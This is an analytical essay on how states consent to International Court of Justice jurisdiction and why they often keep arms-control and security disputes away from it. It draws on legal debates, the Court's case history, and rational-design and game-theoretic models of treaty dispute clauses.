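# Why States Avoid Compulsory International Court of Justice Jurisdiction over Security Treaties

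## How the Court gets jurisdiction over a state

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, decides legal disputes between states and answers legal questions from UN bodies. A judgment in a dispute binds both sides, and neither can appeal. But the Court can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented, and most states withhold or narrow their consent where arms control, war or national security is at stake. Judging their reasons requires knowing how a state gives consent, what consent exposes it to, and how a case runs.

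The Court has fifteen judges, who serve nine-year terms. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council elect five of them every three years in separate votes, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both. The Council's permanent members have no veto in these elections. No two judges may have the same nationality. A state that comes before the Court without a judge of its nationality on the bench may appoint a judge for that case.

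Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The Court's *Handbook* (2019) says that private individuals write almost every day asking it to take up their grievances, and that its secretariat sends them all the same refusal. The ICJ can find that a state broke a treaty or some other rule of international law and order it to make good the damage, but it cannot convict anyone. The International Criminal Court, also in The Hague but created by a separate treaty outside the UN system, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes.

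### Five ways to consent

A national court has power over the people in its country without their consent, but international courts have no such power over states, which are free to choose how they settle their disputes. Even the Security Council cannot consent on a state's behalf. In the Corfu Channel case, the Council had recommended that the United Kingdom and Albania go to the Court, but the judges did not treat that recommendation as enough to give them jurisdiction.

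Two states that already have a dispute can sign a special agreement that defines the question and submits it to the Court. Canada and the United States did this in 1979 for their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine. Neither state is the respondent in such a case, and both know what they are asking the judges to decide.

Consent can also come after one state has sued another, an arrangement lawyers call *forum prorogatum*. The applicant files its case, concedes that the Court has no jurisdiction yet, and invites the respondent to accept it. Djibouti did this in a dispute with France over mutual assistance in criminal matters, and France accepted. By the end of 2018, there had been only two such acceptances, both by France.

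Under the remaining routes, the state consents before any dispute exists. Many treaties contain a compromissory clause, which lets one party bring disputes about that treaty before the Court. In 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo filed a case against Rwanda alleging breaches of four treaties, on genocide, racial discrimination, discrimination against women, and torture (NUS Centre for International Law, *UN Updates*, 2026). Each has such a clause. A clause usually covers only the interpretation or application of its own treaty, so an applicant with a wider grievance has to present it as a breach of that treaty. This can fail, as it did when the Congo sued Rwanda in 2002 under nine different clauses and the Court accepted none of them (Vermeer and Akande, *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, 2019).

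Some treaties exist only to settle disputes, and they can cover legal disputes between the parties on any subject. The best known is the Pact of Bogotá, which American states concluded in 1948. Nicaragua relied on it in the 1980s when it sued Honduras over armed actions across their border.

The last route is the optional clause, Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, the treaty that governs the Court and is annexed to the UN Charter. A state may deposit a declaration with the UN Secretary-General accepting the Court's jurisdiction over all legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. These include disputes over the interpretation of a treaty, any question of international law, any fact that would amount to a breach of an international obligation, and the reparation due for a breach. In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany over German arms supplies to Israel, relying on both states'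 declarations and on the compromissory clause of the Genocide Convention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress.

### What "compulsory" means

International lawyers call jurisdiction compulsory when one state can take another to court without asking for its agreement in the particular case. Vermeer and Akande use the word in this sense for the optional clause and for both kinds of treaty. Compulsory jurisdiction still rests on consent, but the state consents in advance, before it knows who will sue it or over what. It can therefore be sued even in a case where it would never sign a special agreement.

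The optional clause was a compromise. When governments designed the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, in 1920, and again when they designed the ICJ, a group of mostly small and middle powers wanted the new court to have jurisdiction over every legal dispute between parties to its Statute. The leading great powers wanted each state to decide for itself, case by case or treaty by treaty. The clause let states that wanted a general obligation accept one among themselves without binding the others.

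In February 1944 a committee of Allied jurists in London recommended that no state should have to accept the new court's jurisdiction, and that the court should have no jurisdiction at all over "essentially political matters". The San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the UN Charter, followed the first recommendation and decided against compulsory jurisdiction. The Court's Statute does not include the second recommendation and refers simply to legal disputes. A state that wants to keep its wars or weapons out of the Court must therefore withhold consent or attach a reservation, a condition that excludes certain disputes from the Court's jurisdiction.

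For a while the optional clause nearly gave the small powers what they had wanted. According to the International Court of Justice, 42 of the 49 parties to the Statute had made declarations in 1935, compared with 23 of 51 in 1945. The number of declarations then grew slowly while the number of states grew fast, and the share has stayed under half since 1970.

### Reciprocity

Under the rule of reciprocity, a declaration applies only between states that have both made one, and each state in a case may rely on the other's reservations as well as its own.

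A reservation that protects a state from being sued also limits that state's own right to sue. Suppose that Arland and Bremia have both made declarations, and that Arland's excludes disputes about military operations while Bremia's excludes nothing. If Arland's army crosses the border, Bremia cannot sue under the optional clause, because Arland's reservation excludes the dispute. If Bremia's army crosses instead and Arland sues, the case also fails, because Bremia can invoke Arland's reservation.

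Dates work in the same way. If Arland accepts only disputes that arise after 2004, and Bremia only those that arise after 2008, the Court cannot hear a dispute between them that arose before 2008, whichever one sues. In general, the Court's jurisdiction covers the overlap between the two declarations. A state that has made no declaration can neither sue nor be sued by this route.

The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), which the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) wrote with six other governments, warns states considering a declaration that a reservation weakens their own chance of bringing a case as much as it shields them from one. It adds that this reciprocity does not extend to formal conditions, such as the date a declaration takes effect or the notice a state must give before withdrawing it.

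### From application to reparation

Suppose Bremia sues Arland over a matter that neither state has excluded from the Court's jurisdiction. Bremia's application names the respondent, the subject of the dispute, and the claimed basis for jurisdiction, and it summarizes the facts. The Court's secretariat sends the application to Arland, informs the press, and circulates it to every state entitled to use the Court, so the accusation is public from the first day.

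If Bremia thinks that its rights are in immediate danger, it can ask for provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect rights while a case is pending. The judges grant them when five things are present:

- the Court appears, at first sight, to have jurisdiction;
- the rights that the applicant claims are at least plausible;
- the measures it asks for have a link to those rights;
- there is a risk of irreparable harm;
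- the matter is urgent.

Such requests take priority over all other business and generally lead to a decision within three to four weeks. In the LaGrand case, between Germany and the United States, the Court decided in 24 hours, and in its 2001 judgment it held that orders granting such requests are binding. This stage matters a great deal to a government wary of the Court. Arland can be bound by an order about a live conflict long before the judges finally decide whether they may hear the case.

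The Court decides whether it has jurisdiction when it rules on preliminary objections, which are the respondent's arguments that the Court lacks jurisdiction or should not hear the claim. Arland must raise them within three months of receiving Bremia's first full written pleading, and the argument about who broke the law then stops until the Court has ruled. Under Article 36(6) of the Statute, the Court settles any dispute about its own jurisdiction. If it upholds an objection, the case ends, and if it rejects them all, the argument about who broke the law resumes. It can also find that an objection is too closely tied to that argument to be decided before the main judgment.

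The International Court of Justice counted 47 cases from 1946 to 2018 in which respondents raised formal preliminary objections, and put the success rate at about two-thirds. Even an objection that fails delays the final decision by more than a year. Vermeer and Akande found that the Court had upheld about 45% of applicants' claims to jurisdiction under the optional clause, 43% under general settlement treaties and 39% under compromissory clauses. The remaining claims were not all rejected, because the totals include cases that the applicant dropped and claims that the Court never needed to decide.

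A case that is not dismissed goes to the merits stage, where the Court decides whether the law was broken. The parties exchange long written pleadings and then argue in open court, usually for two or three weeks. The judges deliberate in secret and decide by majority, with the President breaking a tie. A case takes about four years on average from application to final judgment. Arland can't be sure that staying away would help it, because the Statute lets the case go on without a respondent. The Court must then satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is sound in fact and law.

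If Bremia wins, reparation still has to be settled. The Court often leaves the amount for a later phase, which gives the two governments time to agree on it. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court set the compensation in a separate judgment, without Albania taking part. In the case about the American hostages in Tehran, the United States withdrew before the Court had set an amount.

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every UN member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If one side fails to carry out a judgment, the other may turn to the Security Council, which may, if it thinks it necessary, make recommendations or decide on measures to give the judgment effect. The Court cannot enforce its judgments itself, and each permanent member of the Council can veto action there.

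### Who has accepted, and by which route

Iceland deposited the newest declaration under the optional clause on 26 February 2026. In the text, published in the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2026), Iceland accepts the Court's jurisdiction on condition of reciprocity until it gives notice of withdrawal. Disputes about the law of the sea remain subject to the limits and exceptions that apply under the UN's law of the sea convention. The declaration makes no general exception for military or security matters.

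Iceland became the 75th state to accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, according to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026). These states make up 39% of the UN's 193 members. They include the United Kingdom but none of the Security Council's other permanent members (China, France, Russia and the United States). Most of their declarations carry reservations, so they have accepted less than the total suggests. Canada, for example, now requires six months' written notice from any state that intends to sue it. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) counts this change among the reasons to regard Canada as having effectively withdrawn.

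Treaties extend the Court's jurisdiction much more widely. The Swiss FDFA counts over 300 treaties in force that give the Court jurisdiction, while the International Court of Justice estimates around 400 but says it is not always easy to tell which are still in force. The Court's handbook says that special agreements, declarations and compromissory clauses each account for a third of its cases, but this cannot be right, because its own list has only seventeen special agreements among 148 cases. Vermeer and Akande's count, which covers the 150 cases that states had brought by 1 December 2019, is better.

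| Route | When the state consents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Special agreement | After the dispute arises | 18 |
| *Forum prorogatum* | After the application, if at all | 10 |
| Compromissory clause | In advance | 59 |
| General dispute settlement treaty | In advance | 30 |
| Optional clause | In advance | 53 |

The last three rows overlap because applicants often invoke several bases; together they account for 111 cases. In another eleven, applicants asked the Court to interpret, revise or re-examine an earlier judgment. Eight of the ten cases in the second row date from before 1978, when the Court still listed such applications without waiting for the respondent's answer. The count is some years old. By the end of 2024 the Court's list had reached 196 entries, including requests for advisory opinions, according to the Carnegie Foundation's *2024 Annual Report*.

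About three-quarters of the cases began with one state suing another based on consent given in advance, and recently that consent has come from treaties. All thirteen unilateral applications from 2016 to 2019 invoked a treaty, and only one also invoked the optional clause. Vermeer and Akande offer two explanations. First, a compromissory clause limits the risk to one subject, so cautious governments accept it more readily. When a major treaty lets its parties opt out of the clause, only about a fifth do so on average. Second, the clause is harder to escape, since a state that regrets it may have to leave the whole treaty.

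Russia is the clearest example of how the two routes differ. It has never made a declaration under the optional clause. But in the late 1980s the Soviet Union dropped its reservations to the compromissory clauses of several human rights treaties, and Russia did not resume making such reservations. Georgia used such a clause in 2008 to bring Russia before the Court for the first time, and Ukraine also used this route in 2017. Both suits arose from armed conflict. On Vermeer and Akande's reading, this is the kind of dispute that governments are least willing to let another state take to court unilaterally.

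## Whether judges should decide disputes about vital security interests

In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, the United States Navy set up a cordon, which Washington called a quarantine, to keep further weapons off the island. Six months later, Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised President Kennedy during the crisis, spoke on an American Society of International Law (1963) panel about the quarantine's implications. He said its propriety was not a legal issue. In *Reflections on War and Peace, Collective Security, and the Snapping Hounds*, Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk (1976), quotes Acheson's best-known line, "The survival of nations is not a matter of law."

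Lawyers call a dispute justiciable when a court can settle it by applying law. Acheson thought that disputes about survival are not justiciable. Hersch Lauterpacht, who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, had argued in *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933) that all disputes between states are. In his view, governments call a dispute "political" when they do not want a court to decide it, and the label is no evidence that a court could not.

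People who side with Acheson give three independent reasons: there is too little law on these matters, the stakes are too high, and the judges may be partial.

### Whether there is enough law to apply

In 1970 the Canadian government introduced two bills, one on its coastal fishing zones and one on pollution in the Arctic. It expected other states to object, so it added a reservation to its optional clause declaration that excluded disputes over them from the Court's jurisdiction. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told the House of Commons, in a statement that Penny quotes, that Canada supported the rule of law but would not litigate vital issues "where the law is either inadequate or non-existent". He hoped that states would soon agree on new rules and that the reservation would be temporary.

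Trudeau's argument is more careful than Acheson's. He doubted that judges had a firm basis for a decision, not that the law applied to the Arctic. A judgment on a weak basis can do lasting harm if it fixes a rule while governments are still negotiating one. Later events partly support his view. In 1982 the UN law of the sea convention gave coastal states the power to control pollution from ships in ice-covered waters, which was much of what Canada had claimed. A court ruling in 1970 might well have denied Canada that power.

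Lauterpacht answers that a judge always has law to apply. If no treaty or custom covers the case, the judge can reason from general principles, which the Court's Statute lists among the sources it applies, much as a national judge does when legislation is silent. If the applicant still cannot point to a rule that the respondent broke, the judge decides the case by ruling against the applicant. This is a good answer to the claim that judges cannot decide such cases, but a weaker one to Trudeau's worry that they would decide them badly.

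The Court did not meet Lauterpacht's standard on the question closest to Acheson's. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, it said it could not conclude whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

There is, however, plenty of law on the use of force in general. The UN Charter forbids it except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. US government lawyers knew that this law bore on Cuba. In a memorandum of January 1961, well before the missiles arrived, the US Justice Department (1961) advised that a blockade was a belligerent act, which international law ordinarily justifies only in a state of war. Cuba could challenge its legality before the United Nations and the Organization of American States, the department wrote, but it was not clear whether anyone could raise the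 issue before the ICJ, a doubt about jurisdiction rather than about whether the law applied. Contrary to Acheson's account, the administration also developed a legal case for the quarantine during the crisis. The historian Colman recounts that it presented the quarantine as something short of a traditional blockade, in the hope of winning "world support".

Canada's later conduct raises a different doubt about the argument that the law is too thin for judges to apply. Canada removed the 1970 reservation in 1985, but its new declaration also excluded disputes about earlier events, which arguably kept the old measures out of the Court's reach. In 1994 it added a reservation covering its enforcement measures against fishing vessels in the north-west Atlantic, two days before controversial new enforcement powers took effect. When Canadian officials then seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas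 and Spain sued, the Court applied the reservation and dismissed the case. The Court noted that states sometimes make reservations because they "feel vulnerable about the legality of their position or policy". An outsider can't easily tell a government that thinks the law is missing from one that suspects the law is against it, because both have reason to tell parliament that the law is missing.

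So the argument is weak for wars, which the UN Charter plainly covers, but stronger for new weapons and activities where governments have agreed on little.

### Whether the stakes are too high

Acheson thought that a state will not obey a rule if obeying it would mean the end of the state, and that it is pointless to pretend the matter is a legal one. His argument does not depend on gaps in the law.

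Everyone concedes that a state will react to a threat to its survival. The American lawyer Brunson MacChesney (1963), commenting on the quarantine, argued that if the law refuses to cover that reaction, the state will act outside the law or above it, which is surely worse. He preferred to treat the quarantine as lawful self-defence and to judge it by whether the measures were moderate. Rusk allowed that Acheson's remark had some truth in it, but added, "In a nuclear world, the survival of nations may depend upon law."

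Neither reply shows that a court should be involved, because a government can believe that law governs self-defence and still want diplomats to apply it. Timing is part of the problem, since the missile crisis lasted thirteen days, less time than the ICJ usually takes to issue even an urgent interim order. Lauterpacht had already addressed this. He argued that a state under threat must decide for itself whether to use force, but a court can decide afterwards whether the threat justified it, just as a national court can try someone who claims to have killed in self-defence. If he is right, Acheson's argument is a much stronger objection to interim orders during a crisis than to a judgment four years later.

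Alain Pellet, a French lawyer who has argued many cases before the Court, is concerned about the Court's health. In December 2020 he said that salvation lay in states patiently learning the virtues of judicial settlement, and he did not expect compulsory jurisdiction to bring it about. *Once burned, twice shy* (Fontanelli, 2021) quotes his advice that governments should keep major, politically sensitive disputes away from the Court and send it "lambda" disputes, the unexceptional ones that poison relations between two neighbours without threatening the peace. Stephen Schwebel, then the Court's President, made a similar point in 1998, telling the General Assembly that states tend to turn to judicial settlement when international tension is low. Christian Tomuschat, a German international lawyer whom Fontanelli also quotes, makes the plausible but untested prediction that states forced to submit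 their disputes would have an "abysmal" record of compliance.

After the United States refused to accept the Court's judgment in favour of Nicaragua, the American political scientists Scott and Carr (1987) drew a more radical conclusion. In *The ICJ and Compulsory Jurisdiction*, they proposed closing the optional clause altogether. They objected to consent given in advance. A government that had signed a declaration years earlier might not want to be in court once a real dispute broke out, and "legal niceties aside" they thought it made little sense to call its presence voluntary. They also noted that since 1971 France, China and the United States had revoked their declarations and Turkey had let its own lapse, while the new declarations came from Costa Rica, Togo and Barbados. Small states already suspected that international law served the powerful, and Scott and Carr saw no point in keeping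 a system that made the advantages of the powerful even more obvious.

The same figures support an argument for keeping the clause. In a negotiation, the stronger state can wait, threaten, or withhold aid. In court it has to answer the accusation in public, under the same rules as its opponent, before judges who have one vote each. Small states therefore have good reason to want such a forum, while governments that expect to win by other means have good reason to leave it. If the clause were closed, powerful states would lose very little, but small states would lose a way to sue the powerful states that still accept it.

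Successive UN Secretaries-General have sided with the small states. In *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked every member to accept the Court's general jurisdiction by 2000, without any reservation. In 2012, Ban Ki-moon announced a campaign for more declarations. But the share of UN members with declarations has risen only from 34% in early 2005 to 39% today, and 58 of the 74 declarations that Penny examined carry at least one substantive reservation.

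### How a judgment could work without enforcement

In *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams argued that a judgment for a weak state against a powerful one can matter even if nobody can enforce it. They described some disputes as coordination problems, in which both sides want above all to avoid a clash but each would like the other to back down. A judgment can help them by creating a focal point, an outcome that each side chooses because it expects the other to choose it too.

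As an example with invented numbers, suppose that Arland and Bremia both claim an island worth 10 to each. Each can insist on its claim or yield. If both yield, they share the island. If both insist, they fight, and each loses 20.

| | Bremia insists | Bremia yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Arland insists** | Arland −20, Bremia −20 | Arland 10, Bremia 0 |
| **Arland yields** | Arland 0, Bremia 10 | Arland 5, Bremia 5 |

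If Arland expects Bremia to insist, it does better by yielding, which gets it 0 rather than −20. If it expects Bremia to yield, it does better by insisting, which gets it 10 rather than 5. The same holds for Bremia. There are therefore two stable outcomes, each with one state insisting and the other yielding. The danger is that each government expects the other to yield, so both insist and they fight.

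Now the Court awards the island to Arland. Bremia has good reason to think Arland will insist, so it yields. Arland knows this and insists. Bremia obeys without any threat from the Security Council, because defying the judgment would leave it worse off than losing the island.

The example also shows when a judgment would fail. If losing the island would open Bremia to invasion, Bremia might lose 30 by yielding while Arland insists. It would then rather fight and lose 20, whatever the judges say. This is Acheson's argument, and it holds whenever losing the case is worse than fighting. But if a fight would also mean nuclear war, and each side would lose 1,000, Bremia would again be better off yielding. A public signal of who should yield would then be more valuable than in an ordinary dispute, which is one way to make sense of Rusk's reply. High stakes can make a judgment useless or unusually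 valuable, depending on whether the harm from losing the case or the harm from fighting rises faster.

Some security disputes do not have this structure. If each state gains by building a forbidden weapon whatever the other does, both will keep building it despite a court's judgment. Only inspection and the threat of retaliation can give them a reason to stop. A court might still help by finding out who had cheated, if both sides believed its findings.

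### Whether the judges would be impartial

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, start from the need for findings that both sides believe. In their example, two states agree on a river as their border, and each keeps to its own bank because it fears retaliation. Then the river shifts, and neither can be sure where the border now runs. A neutral tribunal can hear experts and demand records from both states, then announce where the border is. The loser complies because it still fears retaliation.

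Posner and Yoo argue that an international tribunal works only while it serves the interests that both states had when they made their agreement. They call a tribunal dependent when the parties appoint the judges for one dispute and can decline to use them again. Judges with fixed terms and compulsory jurisdiction are independent, and are freer to follow moral ideals or the interests of states outside the case. National courts can be independent because they sit within a political system, in which a legislature can change the law and a government enforces judgments. Posner and Yoo ask readers to imagine the United States with its courts but without Congress or a president. People might take an occasional private dispute to such courts, but would be unlikely to give them much power. Posner and Yoo think that international courts are in much the same position, and that governments will be reluctant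 to use judges they cannot control.

Posner and Yoo's main historical example is awkward for their argument because a tribunal of the kind they recommend did not secure compliance. After the Rio Grande flooded in 1864, the United States and Mexico disputed the Chamizal Tract, the land between the river's old and new courses, and eventually took the question to arbitration. The arbitrators divided the land in 1911. The United States rejected the award, saying the arbitrators had disobeyed their instructions, and the two countries did not settle the matter until 1963.

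Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, answered Posner and Yoo with figures on how governments create and use tribunals. Posner and Yoo had examined eleven tribunals and left out at least fifteen others, all regional. Thirteen of the fifteen had permanent benches, tenured judges and compulsory jurisdiction. By 2002 international tribunals had heard 18,277 cases, more than 80% of them in the previous thirteen years. One-off arbitrations had fallen from 165 between 1900 and 1930 to about 50 over the next sixty years. Governments would be unlikely to keep creating and using new courts if independent judges served them so badly.

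Helfer and Slaughter argue that a government's promise is more credible to other states when an independent judge is likely to detect and declare a breach. A government that wants to be trusted may therefore accept the risk of being found in breach. Governments also keep some control. They decide how to appoint judges and what powers to give them, and judges care about their professional reputation and whether governments accept their rulings. Helfer and Slaughter call this "constrained independence".

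Helfer and Slaughter give the better general account of international courts, but it does not carry over easily to war and weapons. The two European courts, on human rights and European Community law, had the fastest-growing dockets. Individuals can reach both, directly or through national courts, and domestic judges and voters can press governments to comply. The ICJ lacks these advantages. Helfer and Slaughter concede that few states have accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, and that only 24 of the nearly 150 parties to the law of the sea convention had accepted the tribunal it created. They infer what serves states from what states choose. By the same test, most governments seem to think that compulsory jurisdiction over their security would serve them badly.

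The direct evidence on partiality comes from judges' votes. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo, in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), analysed votes in the Court's cases and found that judges supported their home states about 90% of the time. A judge's home state is sometimes right, so this figure alone does not prove bias, but their statistical comparison with other judges' votes gave strong evidence of favouritism. When their home states were not involved, judges also tended to favour states about as wealthy as their own. The study found weaker evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems, and little or no evidence that they favoured their home states' military allies.

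The finding about wealth matters more than the 90% figure. Each side can have a judge of its own nationality, so the two home votes usually cancel out and the other judges decide the case. A state cannot offset a broader leaning among those judges by appointing one of its own. The finding on alliances should reassure a government worried about security cases in particular, but the Court had decided few cases about armed conflict by 2005, and a small sample can easily hide a real effect.

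Governments have accused the Court's judges of different biases at different times. In 1966 the casting vote of the Court's President defeated a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, and many newly independent states concluded that the Court favoured the West. By 1985 the United States was complaining about judges from Warsaw Pact countries.

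### Where the two views part on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about what a government owes its own people and what it owes other states, which no evidence can settle. But each side also relies on claims that can be checked against the Court's history. Posner and Yoo expect independent judges to go beyond what the parties wanted, so one test is whether the Court has stayed within the consent that states gave it. Trudeau relied on a reservation to keep a sensitive dispute out of court. If reservations, exceptions and withdrawal work reliably, a government can accept the Court's jurisdiction and still hold back the cases it fears most, and Acheson's objection matters much less in practice.

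Lauterpacht's proposal that judges review self-defence after the event depends on their being able to find out what the danger was. In 1962 the United States showed the Security Council its photographs of the missile sites in Cuba. If a government keeps its intelligence secret, judges have much less evidence to go on. Pellet and Tomuschat fear that governments will defy judgments on matters they consider vital, whereas Ginsburg and McAdams's theory predicts that even a bitter loser will comply if defiance would leave it worse off.

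## Leaving courts out as a choice of treaty design

In 2012 Albania and Austria signed an agreement on lending each other museum pieces that let either state take disputes about it to the ICJ. Five years later Austria was a leading supporter of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, whose dispute clause commits the parties only to peaceful settlement. Fontanelli compares the two treaties to show where court clauses survive. Austria's respect for international law can hardly explain the difference, since the same government wanted both treaties. A group of political scientists and lawyers looks instead at what each government gains and gives up by adding a court, and whether something else will make the other side comply.

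### Sovereignty costs

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal asked why states make some agreements "hard" and others "soft". They call law hard when it is binding and precise and gives a third party, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply it. Accepting hard law makes a government's promises easier to believe, but it also brings "sovereignty costs", meaning that the government loses some control over its own decisions to an outside authority.

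The sovereignty a state loses under a treaty can be as little as one unwelcome ruling. It loses more when it gives up its say over a whole subject, and more still when an outside body interferes in its relations with its own citizens or its control of its territory. Giving a court jurisdiction adds to the possible loss because nobody can know in advance how judges will rule on disputes that the negotiators did not foresee.

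Abbott and Snidal expected states to lose the most from accepting a court's authority in matters of national security. A government that loses a trade case can compensate the industry that suffers. If judges misjudge a danger and order the government to halt a military operation or give up a weapon, it may be unable to repair the damage. A government can therefore accept a court's jurisdiction over trade disputes while refusing it over security.

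Guzman (2002), in *The Cost of Credibility*, argued that appeals to sovereignty are too vague to explain why states accept a court in one treaty and not in another. Abbott and Snidal's version of the argument is more specific but still hard to test, because the best evidence that a government considered the sovereignty costs high is its refusal to accept a court. As indirect evidence against it, Kalbhenn, Koubi, Spilker and colleagues (2013) found that dispute settlement mechanisms tended to increase participation in environmental treaties, whereas high sovereignty costs should have discouraged states from joining. But environmental treaties rarely affect a country's defences, so this finding is weak evidence about security treaties.

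### Rational design

Snidal later developed a broader approach with Barbara Koremenos and Charles Lipson in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). The paper assumes that states build institutions to further their own goals, so the differences between institutions are not random. It compares institutions by who may join, which issues they cover, how much work a central body does, who controls it, and how easily members can adapt the arrangements. Adding a court to a treaty gives more work to a central body and leaves each member with less control.

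Whether a court is worth including in a treaty depends on the problem the states face. They may be strongly tempted to cheat, disagree over how to share the gains, or be unable to see what the others are doing, and these problems get harder as the number of states grows. Governments seek stronger enforcement when it suits them. The countries that generate most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization (WTO) because the WTO was better at enforcing rules.

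Koremenos and colleagues also insist that members must have their own reasons to follow an institution's rules. If a treaty relies on its members to punish cheating, it will last only if they benefit from doing so. They explicitly set aside crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones. That excludes Acheson's kind of case, so the theory applies to governments negotiating a treaty in calmer times.

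### Which treaties have dispute provisions

Koremenos tested the approach on a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security (which includes disarmament). According to a working paper, *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), one set of coders studied the background of each treaty and recorded the problems its parties faced, while a separate set read the text and answered more than 500 questions about its design. This kept coders from seeing that a treaty provided for a court and then inferring a problem that called for one. *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012) reports that the sample later grew to 234 agreements, 47 of them on security.

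About half of the agreements include a dispute resolution provision. In the book that followed the working paper, Koremenos puts the share at less than a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements. The human rights figure fits poorly with Abbott and Snidal's argument, because human rights treaties directly affect the relationship between a state and its citizens.

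Dispute settlement provisions in treaties vary widely in form, and many do not involve a court. Guzman surveyed 100 treaties and found that only 20 had clauses committing the parties in advance to a decision by a disinterested third party. Of those 20, 12 were bilateral investment treaties.

Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?*, found that treaties are more likely to include a dispute resolution provision when they address uncertainty, an incentive to defect (to gain by cheating while the other side complies), or time inconsistency, where a government expects that it or its successors will later be tempted to break a promise it now wants to keep. Her coders found all three problems in a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius. Mauritius depended on one crop, sugar, and nobody knew how its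 economy would develop. Each state could gain by seizing the other's investments, and Mauritius wanted to bind its future governments so that foreigners would invest.

In the 2009 data, the coders found time inconsistency in 32% of economic agreements but in none of the 25 security agreements. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos 2012) reports that coders rated 36% of security agreements "very precise", against 15% of human rights agreements, and that precise agreements less often give an international body authority over disputes. A limit on the number of missile launchers leaves judges less to interpret than a right to a fair trial does. Koremenos's findings give some reason to expect fewer courts in security treaties even if governments did not mind losing control, although 25 agreements is a small sample.

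### Guzman's model

If a court discourages violations, governments that want a treaty to be kept should almost always give a court jurisdiction over it. Guzman tried to explain why they don't, and he rejected two common answers. He rejected the idea that governments prefer diplomacy because a court still leaves room for it, as when states settle 35 to 40% of WTO complaints before a panel is set up. He also rejected the idea that they fear losing, because a state has so many agreements that it can absorb a loss under one of them, and it can always ignore a ruling, which limits how much it can lose.

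His own answer is that an international ruling leaves the two states, taken together, worse off than if nobody had ruled. When a national court orders a company to pay damages, the winner receives what the loser pays. But a state that an international tribunal finds has cheated mainly loses reputation, which makes other governments warier of making agreements with it, and the victim does not receive what the cheating state loses. When the two states sign the treaty, neither knows which of them will be the loser.

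Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arland and Bremia are negotiating a treaty:

- If both comply, each gains 10.
- If one cheats, it gains 20 and the other loses 20.
- Without a court, there is a 70% chance that both comply.
- If one cheats, it is equally likely to be either.
- With a court, the cheat also loses 10 in reputation.

Without a court clause, each state is equally likely to gain or lose 20 from a breach, so its average gain from a breach is zero. If there is a 70% chance that both states comply and gain 10 each, the treaty is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to each. With a clause, the cheating state keeps only 10 while the victim still loses 20, so each state loses an average of 5 from a breach. The clause is worth having only if it deters enough cheating to outweigh this loss.

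| Chance that both comply, with a clause | Value from compliance | Value from breach | Total for each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.5 | −1.25 | 6.25 |
| 80% | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| 90% | 9 | −0.5 | 8.5 |

The clause is worth including only if it raises the chance of compliance above 80%. If the clause would raise that chance to only 75%, both governments do better without a court, even though both want the treaty followed.

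In general, a state prefers a clause when

*qP + a > f[(1 − p − q)R + q(N + L)] − qL*

Here *P* is the gain from compliance, *N* the cheat's gain, *L* the victim's loss and *R* the reputation lost after a ruling. The chance of compliance without a clause is *p*, and *q* is how much the clause adds to it. If either state cheats, *f* is the chance that it is this one. Signing the clause signals that a state means to comply, and *a* is the resulting gain in reputation, which the example sets at zero.

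The result changes if the ruling transfers money instead of destroying reputation. If the cheating state had to pay the victim 10, a breach would again be worth nothing on average, and any increase in compliance would make the clause worthwhile. This fits Guzman's survey, since investment treaties provide for compensation. The harm from a secret weapons programme is much harder to value in money.

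The result also changes if one state is more likely to breach the treaty. Suppose Arland would be responsible for 80% of breaches and a clause would raise compliance to 90%. The treaty's value to Bremia rises from 3.4 to 7.6, but its value to Arland falls from 10.6 to 9.4. Arland will refuse the clause unless Bremia offers it something in return, and Guzman notes that such payments between governments are hard to arrange. A state that expects to use force abroad more often than its treaty partners has the same reason to refuse.

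Guzman argues that clauses should be rare when the stakes are high, because a loss of reputation is then too small to change anyone's decision. The model supports this less firmly than he suggests. If the gains and losses in the example are ten times larger but the loss of reputation stays at 10, the clause has to raise compliance by only about 1.4 percentage points to be worth having, because each extra point is worth ten times as much. Guzman is right if a court would raise compliance by even less than that. This is plausible for a state that thinks its survival is at risk, but less obvious for an ordinary arms limit.

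A tribunal that sometimes blames the wrong state also deters violations less. Guzman counts rulings that go beyond what the parties agreed as mistakes of this kind, similar to those Posner and Yoo fear from independent judges. He suggests such rulings as one reason few states have accepted the open-ended optional clause.

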